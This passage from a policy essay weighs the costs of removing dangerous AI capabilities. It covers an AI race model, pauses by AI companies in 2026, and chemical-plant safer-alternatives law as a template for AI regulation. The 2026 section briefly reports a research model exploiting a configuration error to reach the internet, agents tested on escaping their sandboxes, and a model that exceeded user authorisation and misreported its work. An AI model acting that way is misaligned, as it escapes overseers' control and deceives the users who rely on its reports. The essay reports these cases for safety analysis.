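Developers can also realistically identify hazards that come from a product's design before training. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver of the Tesla died. Dobbe cites the official investigation, which found that the system could not recognise a crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In a review like a HAZOP, the developers could have asked about "no attention" from the driver before anyone trained the vision system. Developers of an agent can ask the same kind of question about every tool and account they plan to give it.

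A model's tendencies are harder to foresee. Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless, or is bad in only one narrow way, can make a model misbehave in many others. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict such failures from the data before fine-tuning starts, partly by using the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data. It finds that leading AI models are not naturally good at making these predictions. A mistake costs less here than in pretraining because a fine-tuning run is much cheaper to repeat.

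A developer can reasonably expect its next model to be better at hacking, but if those skills come from general improvements, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's did, no particular set of documents accounts for them. The forecast still helps the developer prepare safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its security, and a developer that expects such a model can do that work before training begins.

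## What giving up capability costs a developer

A developer that foresees a dangerous capability still has to decide whether leaving it out is worthwhile. Removing the capability takes work, may weaken the model in useful fields close to the dangerous one, and may let rivals that keep the capability get ahead. O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data and found that the removal work can be cheap. But such experiments can't measure how many customers a company would lose, or how far a competitor would get while the company held back.

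### When removal saves money

Removing a hazard from a chemical plant can save money. Customers buy the finished product, so a stock of toxic intermediate earns nothing, and the owner has to pay for its tank, refrigeration and scrubber. Making the intermediate only as it's needed avoids some of that expense, and the customer can't tell the difference. The saving isn't guaranteed, because the new equipment also costs money, and managers may turn down even a cheaper design, as most did with Higee.

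Removing knowledge of viruses from an AI model doesn't make the model noticeably cheaper to run, because keeping that knowledge in the weights costs almost nothing. The developer might save a little on guards, since a model that knows no dangerous virology needs less screening on that subject. But it may also lose sales to customers who were paying for the knowledge it removed.

The size of that loss depends partly on how customers buy. Suppose a drug company has 10,000 employees, 20 of whom study viruses. If employees choose their own models, a developer that removes virology from its model loses 20 users. If the company picks one supplier for everyone and the virologists have a veto, the developer loses all 10,000. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies now use a variety of models and send some tasks to cheap open-weight ones. This makes the smaller loss more likely,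 because the virologists can use a specialist model while everyone else keeps using the developer's.

Programming is a harder case. According to Mint, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was so strong in the spring of 2026 that the company had frequent outages. If removing a model's ability to write exploits made it even slightly worse at programming, the developer would damage the product its business customers wanted most.

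### Whether customers leave

To measure the loss properly, someone would have to offer similar customers restricted and unrestricted versions of the same model and compare sales. The sales figures reported for 2026 are company totals, so they don't isolate the effect of restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) gives Anthropic's sales as about $17 billion in the third quarter and $33 billion over nine months. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the third quarter's growth at 45 percent. Together, these figures imply sales of less than $5 billion in the first quarter and just under $12 billion in the second.

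Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter when it was keeping Mythos Preview off general sale. They grew more slowly after June, when it began selling Fable 5, a powerful model with guardrails that some users disliked. This isn't good evidence that withholding a model helps sales. Customers couldn't miss a model they had never used, and Anthropic was so short of computing power in the spring that it would have struggled to serve many more of them. The later slowdown also has several possible causes, and thezvi mentions problems with how Fable retains data, the unpopularity of three Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

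The US government is the clearest case of a customer leaving over a restriction. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

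Anthropic had restricted a use without removing any capability, and the agencies left because of a political order, so their departure is a poor guide to how ordinary businesses behave. But an agency that only wanted help with paperwork had to leave along with the military. As with the drug company's virologists, a developer can lose the whole account over a restriction that affects one part of a customer.

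### A race in which safety costs speed

A developer may also hesitate to give up capability because it expects a less careful rival to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by cutting precautions.

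The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

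*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For two developers, A and B, let *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. The formula gives a safety level of 0.5, and the table shows how the developers reach it.

| A's safety | B's safety | Chance that A wins | Chance that A wins without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
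| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 23.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 24.3% |

When developers A and B are both completely safe, each gains by cutting its precautions a little. They keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where either would do worse by cutting further or adding precautions alone. The chance of a disaster is now 50 percent, and each developer is half as likely to win safely as it was at the start. Both would prefer to return to full safety, but neither can return alone without doing worse.

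If enmity is lower, at *e* = 0.5, A gets half a point when B wins safely. A can then expect 0.75 points at full safety, but only 0.74 if it cuts safety to 0.9. Neither developer therefore cuts safety, and the chance of a disaster is zero.

### Rivals and information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster with *µ* = 1.

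| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make a disaster more likely in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

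More surprisingly, knowledge of ability never makes the race safer than complete ignorance. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses only as much safety as its lead allows:

leader's safety = lead/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

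These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has a single race, in which the loser gets no sales and only the winner can cause a disaster. Giving up one unit of safety always adds one unit to a team's score. Teams can't make agreements and verify them, and the model leaves out customers and courts. In the AI industry, the company in second place still earns billions, releases another AI model a few months later and can cause an accident of its own. Competing repeatedly also gives companies a chance to respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

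The model is more useful for working out which precautions a race threatens. A high *µ* means a developer gains little by skipping safety, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards such technologies. For example, a developer gains almost no speed by skipping a filter that adds 1 percent to the computing bill, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Competition is a much bigger obstacle to precautions that take months or remove something customers want.

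### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's rule for a leader in a race where everyone's ability is public. A company can give up some of its lead to improve safety, but keeps going if it has no lead.

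OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times in 2026 even though the leading companies were close together, which suggests that a developer's decision to pause depends on more than how close its rivals are.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | It sold Fable 5 with guardrails |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Two weeks in the summer | It released GPT-6 Astra in September |
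| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Part of September | It resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Until a successor was ready | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | It plans to start in January |

OpenAI's pauses followed specific problems. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the company stopped training in the summer after finding security risks in Astra. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

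OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. The next version followed nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

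Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed training its next generation of models by six weeks so that it could first improve alignment and the security of its weights. He says this latest delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

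The delay costs less than that comparison suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. The company also kept selling its existing models, so it loses only the sales the new model would have added. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic sells nearly $8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have added a tenth to that, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Together, they make up at least 2 percent of its staff of about 5,300.

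Outsiders can't verify most of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Calls to slow down together

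Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out of the race. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would try to coordinate with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday.

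An endorsement requires no sacrifice from a developer until it has to slow down. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and has started working with them, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. The November delay shows that Anthropic will hold back alone for a few weeks, but Amodei wants legislation for anything larger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. According to techtrenches.dev, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for that purpose, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

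A law that binds every leading company removes much of the third cost, because no domestic rival can gain by refusing to slow down. In the worked example, it would hold both developers at full safety, where each does better than at 0.5. The law would need inspectors, because an agreement depends on knowing what precautions rivals are taking. Inspectors could check these precautions without passing on what else they learn, which matters because knowing rivals' abilities increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

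Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a domestic slowdown is too short. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that new rules would burden small companies more than Anthropic. That could well be true, and it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the rules, but they could still reduce the danger.

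### Why they held back

Liability explains some of the caution. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could be sued over harm its models cause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may have claims. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under such a rule, a documented pause would help a company defend itself.

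Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.8 trillion after it went public in November, so its shareholders would lose no more from a disaster that cost $10 trillion than from one that cost $1.8 trillion. Insurance wouldn't make up the difference. Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

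The government has both discouraged and encouraged restraint by AI developers. The Trump administration punished Anthropic in February for refusing some military uses, then in September backed an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither event explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, most of which fell between the two.

Reputation could explain more of the cases. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, apart from any concern for public safety. Better protection for weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Amodei adds that good practices attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested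 in that practice. He gives no figures for this. According to techtrenches.dev, the share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not reflect the announcement.

The companies also knew that they would get most of the benefit later. Every entry in the table of 2026 cases is a delay, not the removal of a capability. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back, but the company then sold models of that class. A developer that permanently left exploit writing out of its models would lose sales for as long as its rivals offered it, and the loss would grow if customers came to rely on the capability.

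## Safer-alternatives laws as a model for AI rules

Few developers will look hard for ways to do without a profitable capability unless they have to. Chemical safety law makes companies look for less hazardous options by requiring a safer-alternatives analysis, in which they must identify and assess such options but usually don't have to adopt them. The American version has barely been tested, because the government repealed it once, before plants had to comply, and has proposed repealing most of it again. AI laws require even less, but legislators could easily add a similar duty to them.

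### What plants must study and what they must adopt

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The program sorts processes at these sites into three levels, of which Program 3 has the most requirements. A 2024 rule requires a safer technology and alternatives analysis for Program 3 processes in the petroleum products and chemical manufacturing industries. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes how the analysis requirement works and proposes cutting it back.

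Every plant in the two industries must look for hazards it could remove or reduce, and must also consider passive, active and procedural safeguards. These requirements put the engineers' hierarchy of controls into law.

A smaller group of plants must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable, meaning that the plant could carry them out successfully within a reasonable time, given technological, environmental, legal, social and economic factors. This group includes plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make gasoline, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. According to the process safety company Primatech, when EPA drafted the rule in 2022, it wanted owners to consider cost last, though they could still reject an option because of cost. The regulation, as reproduced on the website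 CustomsMobile, also requires the team to have expertise in the process and to include someone who works in it.

Only the smaller group has to adopt any safety measures. J. J. Keller's *68.67 Process hazard analysis*, a copy of the regulation, lists the choices: at least one passive measure, an inherently safer technology or design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk as much as a passive one would. So even the strictest version doesn't force a plant to remove a hazard. A refinery can keep its hydrofluoric acid, which is lethal at 30 parts per million, if it adds a suitable barrier.

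If legislators copied this wording into an AI law, it would change very little, because refusal training and sandboxes are roughly passive measures and most large developers already use them. An AI rule would have to specify which measures count. For open-weight models, it could accept only those that still work after outsiders retrain the model for a set number of steps.

### A rule that plants have not yet had to follow

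The table shows how the duty has changed for Program 3 processes.

| Version | Who studies the options | Who assesses practicability | Who adopts a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants | The same plants | Nobody |
| 2019 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2024 | Petroleum and chemical plants | The smaller group | The smaller group |
| 2026 proposal | New processes in any industry | Nobody | Nobody |

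EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) introduced the analysis in the last week of the Obama administration. Most of that rule never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). EPA repealed the analysis in December 2019, arguing that accident rates were no lower in places that already had similar laws. It restored the analysis in March 2024 and added the requirement to adopt a measure, but gave plants until 10 May 2027 to comply. Several states and industry groups challenged the rule in court, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports.

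In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop the adoption and practicability duties and to require the analysis only for new processes. The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda lists the change as a proposed rule. The campaign group Earthjustice still described it as a proposal in late September, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Unless EPA has issued a final rule since then, the 2024 duties are still law in December 2026, and plants have to meet them in five months.

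EPA now objects that no specific data show that the 2024 measures reduce accidents, but its own accident data cover 2014 to 2023, before the rule existed.

EPA's cost argument is stronger. Adopting the measures would cost plants $168.7 million a year, while accidents at those plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year. To pay for itself, adoption would have to prevent about 61 percent of that damage, or 75 percent including the cost of the plants' studies. EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would prevent even half.

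EPA acknowledges that this calculation leaves out some kinds of damage. The calculation also relies on ten years without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths at covered plants since 2004, a small fraction of the death toll at Bhopal. Much of the value of removing a hazard comes from preventing accidents too rare to appear in ten years of records.

EPA also notes that six of the 43 refineries using hydrofluoric acid in this way caused 89 percent of the group's accident costs, and tentatively concludes from this that most of the others manage the risk well. But if severe accidents are rare, a few refineries will account for most of the damage in any decade, even if all 43 are equally dangerous.

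The 662 plants with a duty to adopt measures had accidents that affected people or property off site about six times as often as other registered sites. EPA points out that these plants had only 27 percent of such accidents, but they make up less than 6 percent of all registered sites. Part of the difference in rates comes from how the group is defined, because a past accident is one of the criteria for including a plant.

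The other dispute is about who should decide when a safer technology is appropriate. EPA now says that owners are in the best position to judge. Primatech reports that in 2024 EPA thought it might be unreasonable to rely on owners, because they give too much weight to initial costs and adopt fewer measures than the risk justifies. Replacing or modifying a refinery's hydrofluoric acid unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million. The owner pays all of that, while much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. An AI developer that removes a capability is in the same position, because it loses the sales while most of the people it protects are not its customers.

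EPA wants to keep the duty to do the analysis for new processes, when a designer can still remove a hazard cheaply. This part of the duty may be the most useful for AI, where the equivalent is a new pretraining run, before the developer has settled on the data.

### New Jersey and Contra Costa County

Evidence about whether these duties work has to come from places with older rules. New Jersey makes plants review inherently safer options and justify rejecting them, but doesn't make them adopt any. Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, expects plants to adopt inherently safer systems as far as feasible. Plants under both schemes have reported adopting measures, so a compulsory review can evidently lead to changes. But the plants write these reports themselves, and nobody knows which changes they would have made anyway. Accident figures are inconclusive too. The relevant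 industries in New Jersey have between zero and two accidents a year, which EPA had decided by 2022 was too few to support a conclusion. If the average was one a year and the law halved it, a decade would bring about five accidents instead of ten. But even if the law did nothing, there would be about a 7 percent chance of five or fewer accidents in a decade.

A government would have to judge an AI version of the duty by looking at what developers removed and testing whether the removal worked. It could not judge by counting attacks, because serious biological attacks are much rarer than chemical accidents.

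### What AI laws ask for

A California law on consumer products fits AI better than EPA's rule in one respect, because it deals with hazards in the product itself. According to *Material Concerns*, a newsletter from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, once the state lists a product containing a chemical of concern, manufacturers must study whether they can reduce, remove or replace the chemical. The regulator then decides what to do, from taking no action to banning sales.

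The main AI laws have no such step. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code comes closest to a duty to remove hazards because it lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety measure, along with refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access. A company that signs the code must choose appropriate measures and not go ahead while the risk is unacceptable. But it doesn't have to consider filtering before the other measures, or explain a decision not to use it.

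California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. A framework that relied entirely on classifiers and monitoring could comply.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small developer of a model for designing viral proteins would be exempt on both counts. EPA's program applies to any site with enough of a listed substance, whatever the company's size, so its coverage depends more directly on the hazard. A removal duty for AI could similarly apply to any model trained on a listed kind of data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people.

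New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The stricter version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban would not have required developers to consider removing the hazard, because they could have argued that their safeguards made the risk reasonable.

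In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. Scrutiny would then come earlier than it does under rules about release. However, a safety case is an argument that the risk is acceptable, and a developer can base it on strong isolation and monitoring while keeping every dangerous capability. If the review comes partway through a training run, the model will already have learned from much of the data.

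A regulator could fix both problems with one extra requirement. Before pretraining, the developer would list the dangerous capabilities it expects the model to have, state whether it could leave each one out, and give its reasons for any it keeps.

### A draft analysis for an open-weight model

Hendershot recommends that designers ask whether they can eliminate or reduce a hazard, whether the change creates new hazards, which safeguards they still need, and what they can apply elsewhere. The draft below adapts these questions for an imaginary company that wants to publish a general model with strong biology skills. The model's safeguards will be weak once it is public. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

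*Hazard.* Anyone who downloads the model could get detailed help with obtaining, growing or modifying dangerous viruses. The company can't monitor or recall the copies.

*Options.*

| Option | Effectiveness | Capability forgone | Risks shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter virology papers out of the training data | Good against users who only ask questions; weak against users who paste in papers or retrain the model | Detailed virology, for all users | Some researchers move to less guarded models |
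| Put virology in a separable module and delete it before release | Similar to filtering in early tests; little tested against retraining | The same for the public; the company can keep a full version for approved laboratories | Thieves have a full version to steal |
| Restrict access: keep the weights and screen users | Depends on classifiers, user checks and the security of the weights | Running the model privately and modifying it | The company and its approved users have to guard the hazard |
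| No release | Complete for this model, unless someone steals it | The whole model, for the public | Users turn to other models |

The company decides to filter the data and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It will offer the model on its own servers for two months before publishing the weights, so it can still withdraw the model if people use it in unexpected ways. Approved laboratories will be able to connect the model to a private database of the withheld papers.

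Filtering adds about 1 percent to the computing bill and leaves most customers with everything they need. The company prefers filtering to a module because researchers have tested filtering against much longer retraining, and because the company never has to hold a complete version of the model. The company is publishing the model mainly so that people can run it on their own computers, which restricted access would prevent. Not releasing the model would do little good while comparable open models are available.

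The company will first train two small models, one with the filter and one without. It will change its decision and keep the weights private if the filter makes little difference, or if outside testers can restore the knowledge in the finished model for less than $10,000, including the cost of finding the text.

Computing for retraining costs little, so the filter meets the last condition only if the missing text is hard to get. The missing sequences for a protein model are mostly public, so the same form would probably lead the company to restrict access or not release the model.

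The form also includes a question about who bears the remaining risk. Hendershot gives the example of car air bags, which protected most people but sometimes killed children and small adults in minor crashes. A team that checked only whether air bags reduced injuries overall could have missed those deaths. In the draft, virologists without approved access lose the most, which a company could miss if it looked only at average customer satisfaction.

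### Objections to the draft

One objection is that there is no agreed measure of hazard, so the ratings in the table are just opinions. EPA makes a related complaint about the chemical version, saying that an analysis may favour one option if the worry is equipment failure and a conflicting one if it is sabotage.

The draft avoids some of this by naming a single hazard and comparing options for it. A company can give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same test and find that the filtered model answers fewer questions about viruses, without needing a universal unit of danger. The regulator should choose the test, because developers could otherwise pick one that favours their preferred option. Tests can't be used to determine how much vaccine research is worth giving up for a smaller chance of an attack. Someone has to make that judgement in any case, and the form requires them to write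 it down.

Trade secrets are a more practical difficulty, because both rivals and people hoping to reverse a developer's data filter would like to know how it works.

Existing laws separate what a regulator sees from what the public sees. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. For security reasons, EPA has proposed removing the map from its public search tool for hazardous sites and limiting searches to the county level. An AI developer could give the full analysis to a regulator and publish only the hazard, the options and the decision. The regulator would have to pay enough to hire staff who can keep secrets and understand training data.

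The best-supported objection is that companies can comply only on paper, by filling in the form, declaring every alternative impracticable and changing nothing. EPA now argues much the same about its own rule, saying that a practicability assessment brings no safety benefit unless the plant then adopts an alternative.

That goes too far, because a study can change an owner's mind. Hendershot writes that hazards certainly "will not be eliminated or reduced if nobody ever asks the question". Studies also cost much less than adoption. EPA estimates that the studies and assessments make up about a fifth of the yearly cost of the three duties, and adoption the rest. Still, a study is easy to fake if nobody outside the company checks it. An AI law could require developers to submit the results of the small trial models and let the regulator repeat a sample of them. For open-weight models with dangerous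 biology skills, the law could also copy California's product law and let the regulator restrict a release if the developer's reasons for rejecting a filter are poor.

The hardest objection is that the rules would not bind developers in other countries. If one country's developers filter their models and a foreign company publishes an unfiltered one a few months later, an attacker can download the foreign model.

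Part of the answer is to base the duty on where a product is sold, as California's product law does by covering manufacturers whose products people can buy in the state, wherever the factory is. An AI law could likewise cover foreign companies that sell access to their models, and businesses that host downloaded models for paying customers. It could not stop someone from downloading free weights and running them at home. The duty would only delay that person until an unfiltered model of similar ability appeared, so the analysis should include an estimate of how long that will take. If such a model is already available, the developer can cite this as a reason for not removing the capability. That would be a weak reason to skip a cheap filter, but a fairly good reason not to cancel a release.
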